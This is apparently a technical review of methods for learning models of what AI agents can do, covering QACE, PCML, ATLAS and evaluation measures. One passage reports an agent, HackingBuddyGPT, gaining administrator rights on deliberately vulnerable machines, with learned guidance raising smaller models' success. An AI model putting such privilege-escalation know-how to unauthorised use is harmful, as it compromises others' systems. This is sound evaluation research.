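Another weakness of realizability is that it requires only that some sequence of primitive actions exists, not that the agent's own planner or policy would find it. Yet Verma and colleagues introduced capabilities because capabilities depend on how well the agent plays.

The difference matters only for an agent that doesn't search exhaustively, since an exhaustive search will find any sequence that exists. Suppose an agent's policy makes it go round in circles whenever it starts in a certain corner, although the right keystrokes would take it from there to the key. The capability of getting the key from that corner would still count as realizable for this agent.

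The queries do test what the agent manages to do, which gives the learned model some protection against such mistakes. But the algorithm tries only a few of the states that each description covers, and the theorem extends to the rest only on the assumption that the agent can use any sequence of actions that exists. If a manager plans to give the robot a goal and walk away, the theorem therefore guarantees only what the robot's controls make possible, and the evidence that the robot can reach the goal on its own has to come from the queries.

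### Tests on four games

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on four grid games:

| Game | What the player has to do | Predicates in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Zelda | Defeat Ganon, get the key and leave through the door | 7 |
| Cook-Me-Pasta | Combine ingredients in the right order, some of them behind a locked door | 6 |
| Escape | Push blocks into holes to reach the cheese | 6 |
| Snowman | Assemble a snowman from three pieces, carrying one at a time | 8 |

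The experimenters used two types of agent. Search agents used A*, a standard search algorithm, to look for a path whenever they had to reach a state. Policy agents followed rules the experimenters wrote by hand. For each game and grid size, the experimenters generated a random level and used a solution to it as the recording.

In all four games, the algorithm needed more queries on larger grids. It also needed more for the policy agents than for the search agents in almost every case, because the policy agents often failed to reach the waypoints. Verma and colleagues attribute these failures to waypoints that didn't match the route the policy would take. But the policy agents answered each query faster, since they only had to follow their rules, while the search agents had to explore the game.

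These experiments measured how many queries the algorithm needed and how long they took, but not whether the descriptions were correct. For correctness, Verma and colleagues rely on the theorems. They also didn't test any agent with a learned policy, although the paper's introduction gives game-playing agents with black-box policies as an example of systems that even experts struggle to understand. A learned policy may work in one part of a level and fail in another for no obvious reason. An A* agent doesn't have such gaps, so its capabilities are whatever the game allows. The tests therefore show that the method runs with different kinds of agent, but not that it can find the limits of an unreliable one.

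### Do the descriptions help people?

For the user study, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and split them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game. One group then read descriptions of the five keys, and the other read plain-English descriptions of six learned capabilities, which a program had generated from templates.

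The participants first chose from a list a short summary for each description. They then answered five questions, each with pictures of a starting state and an end state. They had to choose the sequence of keys or capabilities that would lead from one to the other.

The capability group answered all five questions faster than the keystroke group, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The capability group also got more answers right, but Verma and colleagues report a significance test only for the times. Their results cover 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. They say they discarded 23 responses, which would leave 85 people rather than 84, but one missing response wouldn't change the conclusion.

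The summaries people chose show how well they understood each description. All 43 people in the capability group correctly identified "go next to Ganon", "go next to the key", "defeat Ganon" and "open the door". For "go next to the door", 9% chose "go next to the wall" instead, and for "pick up the key", 16% chose "break the key".

The study supports the modest claim that people reason more easily with capabilities than with keystrokes. Part of the advantage probably comes from the length of the answers. In the survey's sample question, the keystroke group had to compare sequences of a dozen or more key presses and trace each one across the grid. The capability group could also use the short summaries they had chosen, all of which the experimenters had written. The study didn't include a third group with a list of capabilities written by a person, so we can't tell how the learned descriptions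 compare with an ordinary manual. The questions also asked how to reach a state, whereas a manager would often want to know where the agent will fail.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

All of this assumes that someone has already supplied the predicates and written a test for each one. The grid games required six to eight short definitions, but for a warehouse robot with cameras, writing a reliable test for "the package is damaged" could be a whole project. Verma and colleagues mention two ways to arrive at a vocabulary the user understands. One is to find out which concepts the user already has, and the other is to teach the user a fixed set, as tutoring software does.

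Other researchers let a program create the vocabulary. In 2018, George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez published a method that starts with the skills a robot already has and, as Verma and colleagues describe it, learns symbols that capture when each skill will be useful. The capability algorithm instead starts with concepts and looks for skills. Symbols created by a program suit the robot's skills, but a person has to work out afterwards what they mean.

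*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only a little human help and no predefined predicates. A person demonstrates skills, labels them, and says which pictures show the same situation. The result is a map of situations connected by skills, and a logic solver searches for the simplest PDDL model that would generate exactly this map. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the method worked out the rules from demonstrations with three cubes and three pegs and applied them to larger versions. Lorang and colleagues report that the remaining failures came from the robot's movements rather than its reasoning. The method assumes that the map is complete and free of errors, and even the smallest version of the puzzle has 27 situations. All the tests were in simulation.

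Language models can supply predicates with readable names. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with no predicates. It has a robot try out its skills and asks the language model for a new predicate only when the current symbolic model can't explain what happened. Suppose a robot tries to load two trucks and succeeds with only one, although the symbolic model predicts success for both. The system shows the language model pictures of the two attempts and asks for a property that distinguishes them. The answer might be "the ramp is down". The system keeps the new predicate only if it helps to explain all the attempts so far. It also asks for a predicate when a success and a failure appear to have changed the same facts.

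Yang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 in a simulated kitchen with five skills. A planner used each learned model on 20 easy, 20 hard, and 10 impossible problems. For the impossible ones, the correct result was to find no plan. The table shows the average share of problems each method got right.

| Source of the model | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
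| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Simulator's built-in predicates | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| Language model inventing predicates in batches | 23.3% | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| SkillWrapper with randomly chosen attempts | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

The invented vocabulary came close to the expert's on easy problems but fell well behind on hard ones. SkillWrapper and the batch method both used a language model to invent predicates, so the large gap between them suggests that *when* the system asks for a predicate matters a great deal. As the last row illustrates, a model that hardly ever finds a plan will get every impossible problem right.

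Yang and colleagues also prove that the learned model agrees with every attempt the system has observed, and that the model's errors shrink towards zero as the system collects more data. For the second result, they assume that the language model always labels correctly whether a predicate holds in a picture. This strong assumption creates a particular problem for an assessor, because the language model's labels determine what a predicate such as "the ramp is down" means, and those labels may not match the user's judgement. With a hand-written test, the user could check the meaning.

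Several related systems appeared around the same time. Yang and colleagues describe two that need some predicates or partial action descriptions to start with. One, from 2025, writes predicates as Python code, and the other, from 2026, selects them from a pool of candidates. The same line of research includes *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) and *STRIPS-WM* (2026), which learns STRIPS-style models from images.

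Most of these systems invent vocabularies for planning, and a planner needs only the facts that affect whether the robot's skills work. Yang and colleagues found that their system invented most of its predicates because some skill depended on them. No other skill depended on spreading peanut butter, so the system could represent it only because of its second rule, which compares the effects of successes and failures. A fact that doesn't affect whether any skill succeeds would never trigger either rule. For example, a robot can load, drive and unload warm milk as successfully as cold milk, so a manager who cares whether the groceries stayed cold would have to add that predicate by hand.

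## What changes when outcomes are random or the agent is a language model?

The interrogation and capability algorithms assume that an action or capability always has the same outcome when the agent uses it in the same state. But real robots sometimes drop things, and an agent built on a language model may handle the same request differently the second time. When outcomes vary, the assessor learns much less from a single answer.

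### What a single answer can still rule out

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes drops a package while loading it, leaving it damaged at the depot. If outcomes were fixed, one dropped package would disprove any model in which loading puts the package in the truck. When outcomes are random, the drop may be due to chance, and it fits both a model in which the robot drops one package in five and one in which it drops one in a hundred.

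The model therefore has to list each possible outcome with its probability. PPDDL, a probabilistic extension of PDDL that Håkan Younes and Michael Littman published in 2004, has a notation for this:

```
(:action load_truck
  :parameters   (?package ?truck ?location)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?location)
                     (at ?package ?location))
  :effect       (probabilistic
                   0.8 (and (in ?package ?truck)
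                            (not (at ?package ?location)))
                   0.2 (damaged ?package)))
```

One answer can still disprove this entry if it shows an outcome that the entry leaves out, such as the robot putting the package into the wrong truck. But no number of runs can prove that an outcome is impossible, because a rare outcome may not have happened yet. An outcome with a probability of 1% will be missing from 20 runs about 82% of the time. The assessor would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

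The assessor estimates the probabilities by repeating the loading and counting each outcome. If the robot loads 16 packages out of 20 and drops four, the estimates are 80% and 20%. The table shows how uncertain the 80% estimate is after different numbers of runs, using 95% intervals from Wilson's standard formula.

| Runs | Successful loadings | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
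| 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 400 | 320 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs. The formula also assumes that the runs don't influence each other and that all start under the same conditions.

### QACE: possible outcomes first, probabilities second

QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation) is the method from the 2023 café-robot paper. In the paper's example, when the robot is given the command pick-item, it picks up the item 70% of the time, runs out of charge without picking it up 20% of the time, and changes nothing the remaining 10%.

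A fixed plan is a poor test of such a robot. If the plan is to pick up a can, move to the dishwasher and put the can in, and the first step fails, the remaining steps make no sense. Verma and colleagues therefore have the robot follow a policy, which specifies a capability for each state that might arise. Their queries have five parts:

- a starting state
- the policy
- a condition for stopping
- a limit on the number of steps
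- the number of attempts, written η.

For example, the robot might start at a table with a soda can. Under the policy, it should pick up the can if its arm is empty, move to the dishwasher if it is holding the can, and put the can in once it gets there. The answer consists of every state change in all η attempts, and whether the robot met the stopping condition at least once.

The assessor writes the policy, so the finished model describes what each command does, not what the robot achieves when it plans for itself. The robot uses its own planner only to carry out each command, for example by turning pick-item into arm movements.

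Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many candidate models and no algorithm could eliminate them one at a time. QACE therefore ignores the probabilities at first. For load_truck, it would first establish only that the package ends up either in the truck or damaged. Without probabilities, the number of candidates is finite, and QACE fills in one place at a time by comparing versions of the entry, as the interrogation algorithm does.

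It also finds its queries the same way, with a planner and two copies of the world. The planner now has to handle random outcomes, so its solution is a policy. Both copies receive the same outcome at each step. Verma and colleagues used the planner PRP.

Preconditions are still fairly easy to test. As before, the assessor can take a state in which the capability works, remove one fact and have the robot try again. One attempt is enough, because in PPDDL chance affects a capability's outcome but not whether it can start.

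This requires the simulator to distinguish between a command the robot could not execute and one it executed without changing anything. Otherwise, when a pick-item attempt changes nothing, as happens 10% of the time, an assessor could mistake the result for a missing precondition.

If the robot can't execute some step of a policy, QACE looks for another starting state. It keeps a pool of useful states, collected by exploring with the capabilities it has already modeled. In the worst case it has to search at random for a state where a capability works, which is the password problem again.

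For effects, QACE adds a fact to the possible outcomes if the fact appears after any of the η attempts. Once it has all the preconditions and possible outcomes, it calculates each outcome's probability from the recorded runs by dividing the number of times the outcome occurred by the number of times the robot used the capability.

### What QACE's guarantees require

Verma and colleagues prove that the model from the first phase is sound if the agent's true model can be written with the user's predicates and possibly some others. The model is also complete if the user's predicates include all those the true model needs. Soundness here means that every precondition and effect in the model is real, so a sound model can still omit a precondition that the user's predicates can't express.

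The completeness result also requires every possible outcome to occur during the tests, a condition the theorem doesn't mention. The experiments used five attempts per query, and an outcome with a probability of 10% is missing from all five 59% of the time. But several queries test the same capability, and Verma and colleagues calculate that QACE observes each capability at least 2 × |P| × η times, where |P| is the number of predicates and η is the number of attempts per query. For the café robot's five predicates, that is 50 times. With 50 observations, the chance of missing the 10% outcome falls to about 0.5%, but the chance of missing a 1% outcome is still 61%. Someone who wants to know whether the robot ever drops boiling water should therefore choose η according to the rarest outcome that matters.

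A second theorem is that the probabilities converge to the true values as η grows without limit, provided that the first phase found the correct model and the outcomes are identifiable. Outcomes are identifiable if, from at least one state, each leads to a visibly different result. For load_truck, the package must be undamaged in that state, because dropping an already damaged package looks as though nothing happened.

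The proof counts only runs from states in which the assessor can tell the outcomes apart, but the algorithm as described divides by all runs of the capability. If half the recorded loadings involved packages that were already damaged, dividing by all loadings would halve the estimated probability that the robot drops a package.

The paper also contains a doubtful lemma, which says that the planner can always find a policy that is certain to make the two versions disagree. The proof sketch covers only the last step of the policy, not how the robot gets there. Suppose QACE is testing the action of putting an item down, but the robot starts with an empty arm. It first has to pick something up, and one time in five it will run out of charge instead, so no policy is certain to succeed. This matters less in practice because QACE can start with an item already in the robot's hand, and one successful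 attempt out of several may be enough.

### QACE compared with GLIB

Verma and colleagues compared QACE with GLIB, an exploration method in which an agent picks its own random goals. If the agent can't find a plan for its goal after a set number of tries, it takes a random action, according to *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* (2025), which builds on GLIB. In *GLIB*, Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020) found that the method beat earlier exploration methods on planning benchmarks and on a simulated robot arm.

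GLIB comes in two versions. GLIB-G picks goals about particular objects, such as getting package p1 into truck t1, and GLIB-L picks general ones, such as getting some package into some truck. Neither searches specifically for situations where two candidate models make different predictions.

The experiments used five simulated agents:

| Agent | Predicates | Capabilities | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|
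| Café server robot | 5 | 4 | whether picking up an item succeeds, for example |
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | handling a box can destroy it |
| Driving agent | 4 | 2 | driving can cause a flat tyre |
| First-responder robot | 13 | 10 | whether victims recover, depending on where they receive treatment |
| Elevator controller | 12 | 10 | moving from one elevator to another |

Each method learned from a single problem with at most seven objects and was then tested on problems with more objects. The experimenters ran each method 30 times per agent, with a four-hour limit. They could not connect GLIB to the café robot's planning system, so the comparison covers the other four agents.

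The accuracy measure is how often outcomes drawn from the learned model differ from those in 3,500 random transitions from the true model, with one draw per transition. Even a perfect model would score above zero because outcomes are random. For example, two independent draws from the three outcomes of pick-item differ 46% of the time. The plots therefore show the true model's score for comparison.

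QACE finished sooner than GLIB for three of the four agents and learned a more accurate model of the more complex ones. With at most 4% as many samples as GLIB-G, it matched the accuracy at which GLIB-G stopped improving. GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals that it took few steps before time ran out. GLIB-G took many steps but got stuck when it had learned something wrong, because it kept making and following the same plan. When Verma and colleagues compared QACE's probabilities directly with the true ones, the difference was close to zero for every agent.

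GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot. The paper attributes this to the robot having only two capabilities, one of which has a fixed outcome. But the appendix lists four capabilities for the robot. The explanation fits the driving agent, which can only drive and change a tyre, so either the explanation is wrong or the paper mixes up the two agents.

The comparison favours QACE in one respect, since Chitnis and colleagues designed GLIB for an agent that learns for its own purposes, not for an outside assessor. The comparison also doesn't show how much better than QACE a method could be. The 2025 paper on guided exploration describes a way to estimate such a limit for GLIB, using an explorer that knows the true model and tries capabilities whose effects the learned model gets wrong. No real assessor could do this, but the explorer's results give a standard for judging methods that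 lack the true model.

### Describing an agent that will attempt anything

A café robot either can or can't execute pick-item in a given state. An agent built on a language model will usually try whatever someone asks, and the attempt may succeed, fail or have side effects. Preconditions don't describe such an agent well because it can start on any request in any state. It also has no fixed list of capabilities to publish.

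Bramblett and colleagues released a method for such agents, PCML (Probabilistic Capability Model Learning), as a preprint in December 2025. PCML describes a capability by its intent (the result someone asks the agent to bring about) and a set of rules. Each rule gives a condition and the possible outcomes when it holds. The condition can combine facts with "and", "or" and "not" in any way, unlike the plain lists of preconditions in STRIPS.

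Their example is a household robot with the intent of cleaning a room. One rule applies if the robot has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The room is clean and the robot has lost its charge | 50% |
| The room is clean and the robot is at the charger | 25% |
| The robot has lost its charge and the room is not clean | 25% |

The robot therefore cleans the room 75% of the time under this condition. The user also learns that the robot will probably need recharging afterwards, which a success rate alone would not show.

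PCML needs the vocabulary, a way to give the agent tasks, and a simulator that can return to its initial state and any state already visited. Unlike the interrogation algorithm, it doesn't need to create arbitrary starting states. It finds possible intents by taking random steps in the simulator and recording which facts change. If package p1 ends up in t1, "p1 in t1" becomes a possible intent, and so does "p2 in t1", because p2 is also a package. PCML adds more intents when new changes occur during questioning. In the experiments, each intent was a single fact.

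### How PCML narrows the candidates

PCML keeps a pessimistic model and an optimistic model. To build them, it groups states by the set of outcomes it has observed from each.

Suppose it asks the delivery robot to get p1 into the truck, and the vocabulary records only whether the ramp is down and whether the ground is wet. It has tested two of the four possible states:

| State | Outcomes observed | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
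|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp down, ground dry | loaded, dropped | loaded or dropped | loaded or dropped |
| Ramp up, ground dry | no change | no change | no change |
| Ramp down, ground wet | not tested | no prediction | either rule could apply |
| Ramp up, ground wet | not tested | no prediction | either rule could apply |

The pessimistic model applies each rule only in the states where PCML has observed it. The optimistic model applies each rule in every state except those that belong to another group. Every model that accounts for all the observations lies between the two.

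If PCML now tests the third state and the robot again either loads the package or drops it, that state joins the first group. The pessimistic model gains a prediction and the optimistic model loses an alternative, so fewer candidate models remain between them. If the outcomes were unexpected, the state would form a new group with its own rule.

SAM and the interrogation algorithm assume that preconditions are a simple list of facts, which lets them draw conclusions about states they haven't tested. PCML allows any condition, so its pessimistic model can't predict anything about an untested state. With 20 facts there could be more than a million states, though the agent may be able to reach only a small share of them.

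Grouping states by their possible outcomes can also hide differences in probability. As the paper describes PCML, each group has a single set of probabilities. Suppose the robot loads 90% of packages when the ground is dry and 10% when it is wet, and drops the rest. Both states have the same possible outcomes, so PCML would group them together and, with equal numbers of runs in each, estimate a loading rate of 50% for both. More runs would not reveal the difference, but estimating the probabilities separately for each state would.

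### How tree search constructs the tests

The agent's next task should lead to a situation where the two models predict different results. PCML searches for such tasks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which simulates many sequences of moves and focuses on the promising ones. Here each move is a capability that the assessor could ask for next. The search runs inside the two models, so it takes none of the agent's time.

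The search begins with both models in the same state. Whenever it adds a capability to a sequence, it calculates the outcomes that each model predicts and gives the sequence a higher value if the predictions differ more. To decide which capability c to try next in state s, it picks the one with the highest score:

```
score(s, c) = Q(s, c) + κ · √( ln N(s) / N(s, c) )
```

Q(s, c) is the average value the search has found so far for using c in s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(s, c) is the number of times it has tried c there. The constant κ, which Bramblett and colleagues set to √2, controls how much the search favours capabilities it has rarely tried.

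For example, suppose the search has visited a state 100 times. It tried driving 90 times, with an average value of 0.5, and loading 10 times, with an average value of 0.2. Driving scores 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82, and loading scores 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16. The search therefore tries loading next, although driving has the higher average, because 10 trials are too few to dismiss loading.

After 1,000 rounds, PCML builds a policy from the results that picks the capability with the highest Q in each state. The agent follows this policy 25 times, and PCML records everything that happens in its data. The next query usually starts from one of the states where the agent ended up, preferably one it has rarely visited.

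Bramblett and colleagues wrote two versions of the search. PCML-E tracks the exact probability of every state under both models. PCML-S follows one sampled state at a time and gives a reward only when it reaches a state that is possible under one model but impossible under the other. A single observation of the agent in such a state disproves one of the models.

### When the two models agree

Bramblett and colleagues prove five theorems about PCML. The first is that the optimistic and pessimistic models both include every transition in the data, and that the pessimistic model includes no others. This theorem relates the models only to what PCML has already observed. (The theorem as printed calls the optimistic model "sound", but the proof shows that it is complete.)

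The second and third theorems relate the pessimistic and optimistic models to the agent's true model. If the vocabulary can express the true model, a finite number of further observations would make the two models agree. If PCML has also observed every possible outcome of every capability in every state, two models that agree are both correct, though their probabilities may be inexact.

Without that condition, the two models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose PCML asks the robot to load a package once in each state, and the robot succeeds every time. Both models then predict success everywhere, even if the robot drops one package in five. The fifth theorem extends the result to every model between the two. Its statement omits the condition, but its proof relies on complete data. With 25 runs per query, PCML will rarely miss an outcome that occurs 20% of the time, but in 78% of queries it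 will miss one that occurs 1% of the time.

By the fourth theorem, the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones with infinitely many samples. The proof relies on estimating them separately for each state, so it doesn't apply to groups whose states have different probabilities.

In practice, PCML stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row have revealed nothing new, even if the two models still disagree. It then returns the pessimistic model.

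All this assumes that the agent's behaviour depends only on the current state and the request. An agent that remembers earlier conversations might do better on its tenth attempt than on its first, so there would be no fixed probability to estimate. An assessor could avoid this by clearing the agent's memory before each run, but the results would describe only how the agent behaves without those memories.

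### What the learned models revealed

Bramblett and colleagues tested PCML on five kinds of agent:

| Environment | How the agent chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Overcooked, a simulated kitchen | a policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| MiniGrid, the grid with locked doors and lava | GPT-4.1-mini |
| SayCan, a robot arm with four blocks and a cup | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Rendered Blocksworld, pictures of three blocks | Phi-4-multimodal-instruct, a vision-language model |
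| Several planning benchmarks with random outcomes | LAO*, a search algorithm |

One experiment compared PCML with a version that asks for random sequences of 30 capabilities and learns from the results in the same way. This isolates the benefit of choosing good tests, which the comparisons with FAMA and GLIB could not do.

Choosing tests rather than running random ones reduced the learned model's error, measured as the average difference between its probabilities and the frequencies in a separate set of runs. The error was about 60% lower with PCML than with random tests in MiniGrid and Overcooked, and about 20% lower for SayCan, where the agent behaved so erratically that planning tests helped less. In Blocksworld with LAO*, random testing needed 19 times as many capability executions to reach the same accuracy. In Rendered Blocksworld and an elevator benchmark, PCML learned faster at first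 but then levelled off, because the agent could not reliably reach the states where tests would have been informative.

Before measuring accuracy, the experimenters removed every rule under which the agent never achieved its intent. The figures therefore show how well PCML describes what the agents can do, but not how well it describes the conditions under which they always fail.

The learned models revealed several surprising behaviors. The GPT-4.1-mini agent, which had trouble getting the key when it started nearby, reached the north-west quarter of the grid only 10% of the time when told to go there. On the way, it tended to pick up a key it didn't need and open a door that wasn't blocking it. The SayCan robot put the green block on the yellow one in only about 6% of attempts, and in 40% it picked up the whole tower instead. Its object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green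 one when the two were close together.

When told to place block A, LAO* always put it on block C if C was clear, and otherwise on B, because of how it breaks ties between equally good plans. From the learned model alone, a user couldn't tell whether the agent prefers C or is unable to use B while C is clear. Bramblett and colleagues describe making this distinction as an open problem.

They also tried to generalise the rules from particular objects and places to all similar ones, as the earlier capability algorithm did when it merged two ways of defeating Ganon. The resulting models were inaccurate. The MiniGrid agent could get the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others that were connected in the same way. PCML therefore learns separate rules for particular objects and places, and the user has to read a longer model.

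Bramblett and colleagues report these percentages without intervals. With a single query of 25 runs, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 25%. The MiniGrid vocabulary records only which quarter of the grid the agent is in, so the 80% success rate for getting the key from the north-west is an average over different starting cells. The agent might always succeed from some of these cells and always fail from others. The apparent randomness would then come from a missing predicate, and the rate would change with the mix of starting cells.

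The three language models are also small, so the results are better evidence of what PCML can reveal than of how well language-model agents perform in general.

### Learning an agent's habits from its logs

PCML needs a vocabulary and a simulator. For many language-model agents, an assessor has neither but has plenty of logs. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to describe how an agent usually goes about a task.

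A language model reads the logs and sorts the agent's commands and the replies to them into categories. It merges categories that mean the same thing, then rewrites each log as a sequence of categories. The Alergia algorithm arranges these sequences in a tree that branches wherever two runs diverge. It then merges points in the tree that are followed by similar-looking behaviour, and calculates each branch's probability from how often the runs took it. The result is a Markov chain, a network of states joined by arrows, with a probability on each arrow.

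Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ATLAS on HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the language model. On one machine, the agent regularly found a setting that let it run any command as an administrator. It used the setting immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring, although it already had all the information it needed. The researchers note that the chain doesn't explain why the agent kept exploring.

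They then used the chains to help two smaller language models with the same machines. The table shows how often each model succeeded in 60 runs.

| Help from the chain | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| List of the most common steps to success | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Short strategy written by a larger model | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Longer guide written by a larger model | 8.3% | 21.7% |
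| One suggestion at a time, following the chain | 28.3% | 38.3% |

The improvement in the last row suggests that the chains capture something useful about how to succeed. However, ATLAS also stores the commands that the agent often used for each category, and the smaller models worked on the same machines. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those commands rather than the chains' structure.

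A chain shows things that a list of preconditions and effects leaves out, such as the order in which the agent acts, where it loops and which mistakes it repeats. But it doesn't separate what an action requires from what the agent happens to do beforehand, and it can't show what would happen in situations missing from the logs. A step that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of being absent from all of 20 logs. The user also doesn't choose the vocabulary, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the chains.

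Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention several other systems from 2026 that build models from the behaviour of language-model agents. ProbGuard uses Markov chains to monitor agents while they work, and Trace2Chain uses them to measure reliability. Both need someone to define the states first. TriCEGAR uses decision trees to build its states from logs, so that a program can check the agent's behaviour while the agent runs. PreAct models the environment instead of the agent, to speed up repeated tasks.

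### Letting a language model set the tests

All these methods examine tasks or situations that somebody has already thought of or the agent has already met. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for a "subject", which can be the same model. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a Python program, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It discards the family if it is too similar to an existing one. The subject then attempts the tasks several times, and the program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds, or a failure if it consistently fails.

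With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about 10 cents each. The tasks ranged from logic puzzles to legal texts. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end, so there were more tasks to find.

For tasks without a single correct answer, GPT-4o also judged the results. Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks and the results. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of answers GPT-4o accepted that were correct with the share of correct answers it accepted. A perfect judge scores 1.) *Beyond Benchmarking*, an earlier version of the work, reported 0.9. GPT-4o was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with people on very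 difficult tasks, where an assessor would most want help.

Two of the paper's examples show how hard the scoring can be. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, and the paper presents this as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the instructions literally would have given the same answer.

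In the other example, which the paper presents as a surprising success, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. It described a pyramid that measures 3 units from base to apex but is 5 units tall overall, and these two measurements are hard to reconcile.

This method produces a long list of tasks with scores. The list can reveal abilities and failures that the assessor had no predicate for and would never have thought to test. But it contains no preconditions, so it doesn't show what would turn a failure into a success. It also contains no effects, because most of the tasks end with a written answer and don't change anything in the world. The assessor has to investigate the reasons separately, by changing one condition at a time. For the sentence about the dog, a good first experiment would be to ask GPT-4o to replace "Dog" with a capital letter and see whether the failure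 disappears.

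## How accurate and complete are the extracted models?

Researchers judge a learned model by comparing its text with the true model's, comparing its predictions with what happens, or giving it to a planner and trying out the plans. A model can do very well on one measure and very badly on another.

### One wrong entry out of 216

The Logistics benchmark has 18 facts and six actions, so its models have 216 pal tuples. Suppose a learned model gets 215 of them right, but in the remaining one, load_truck wrongly requires the package to be in the truck already. Loading also requires the package to be at the location, and under the model's conventions a package can't be in both places. The model therefore never allows loading, and a planner that uses it can't deliver anything by truck.

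The table shows the model's scores on different measures. For measures that apply to one action at a time, it gives the average over all six actions.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct pal tuples | 99.5% |
| Listed preconditions that are real (precision) | 94% |
| Real preconditions that the model lists (recall) | 100% |
| Permitted actions that work when tried (precision) | 100% |
| Workable actions that the model permits (recall) | 83% |
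| Truck deliveries for which a planner finds a working plan | 0% |
| Plans that fail | 0% |

The share of correct pal tuples, which Verma and colleagues used to compare their method with FAMA, makes models look especially accurate because the correct value for most tuples is "absent". In the usual version of Logistics, the six actions have only 24 preconditions and effects in total. A model that marked every tuple absent would score 89%, even though it would predict that every action is always possible and never changes anything.

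Precision and recall ignore the absent places, but they still compare only the text. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues give an example in a 2025 workshop paper, *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*. A learned entry for unloading has the right effects, but it requires the truck and the package to be at the location, when the package must actually be in the truck. One of the two listed preconditions is real, so precision and recall are both 50%. The entry is much worse in use than these scores suggest, because it permits unloading only in states where unloading fails.

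Text comparison can also count harmless conditions as errors. For example, SAM kept a condition for load_truck that the package is not already in the truck, which never rules out a loading that would work.

For these reasons, several groups now test the models' predictions instead. They take a set of states, try each action in each state, and check whether the model correctly predicted if the action would work and what it would change. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) reports only recall, because a safe model never permits an action that fails, so its precision is always 100%. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) compares every predicted next state with the true ones in 1,500 states, all from larger problems than those used in training.

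The scores depend partly on how researchers treat actions that a model never permits. Stern and colleagues give such an action a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, which is why the useless Logistics model has perfect precision in the table. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* measures the error in predicted quantities such as fuel, and counts it as zero for an action the program failed to learn. By contrast, *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* sets precision to 0 if the model predicts no next states.

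When outcomes are random, researchers measure the distance between predicted and observed frequencies, as in the tests of QACE and PCML. The average distance can be small even when a model misses the most important outcome. If the robot drops one package in a hundred and the model leaves out drops, the model's probabilities for loading are off by only one percentage point.

### What a common benchmark found

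For a long time, each group chose its own measure. *TempAMLSI* (2021) says the most common one was differences in the models' text. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019), for example, reports a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.87 for learned entries when the program already knew half of the actions, with preconditions the hardest part to learn fully. Of nine earlier learners that Stern and colleagues surveyed, only three had results on whether a planner could solve problems with the learned model.

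Stern and colleagues therefore built a common benchmark, AMLGym, from 20 domains of the International Planning Competition. For each domain, they recorded ten training traces from an agent that followed plans but took a random action 20% of the time. They tested each learned model's predictions on the states from 100 further traces. Then they gave a planner the model and up to ten new problems, and checked whether the resulting plans worked in the true domain.

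They compared four programs that learn from traces. SAM is the cautious learner. OffLAM can handle traces with missing facts, and NOLAM and ROSAME can handle noisy ones. These are some of the results for the first two:

| Domain and learner | Precision and recall of listed preconditions | Precision and recall of permitted actions | Problems solved | Problems with a failed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
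| Childsnack, OffLAM | 0.97, 0.86 | 0.92, 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Childsnack, SAM | 0.63, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.86 | 100% | 0% |
| Goldminer, OffLAM | 0.80, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
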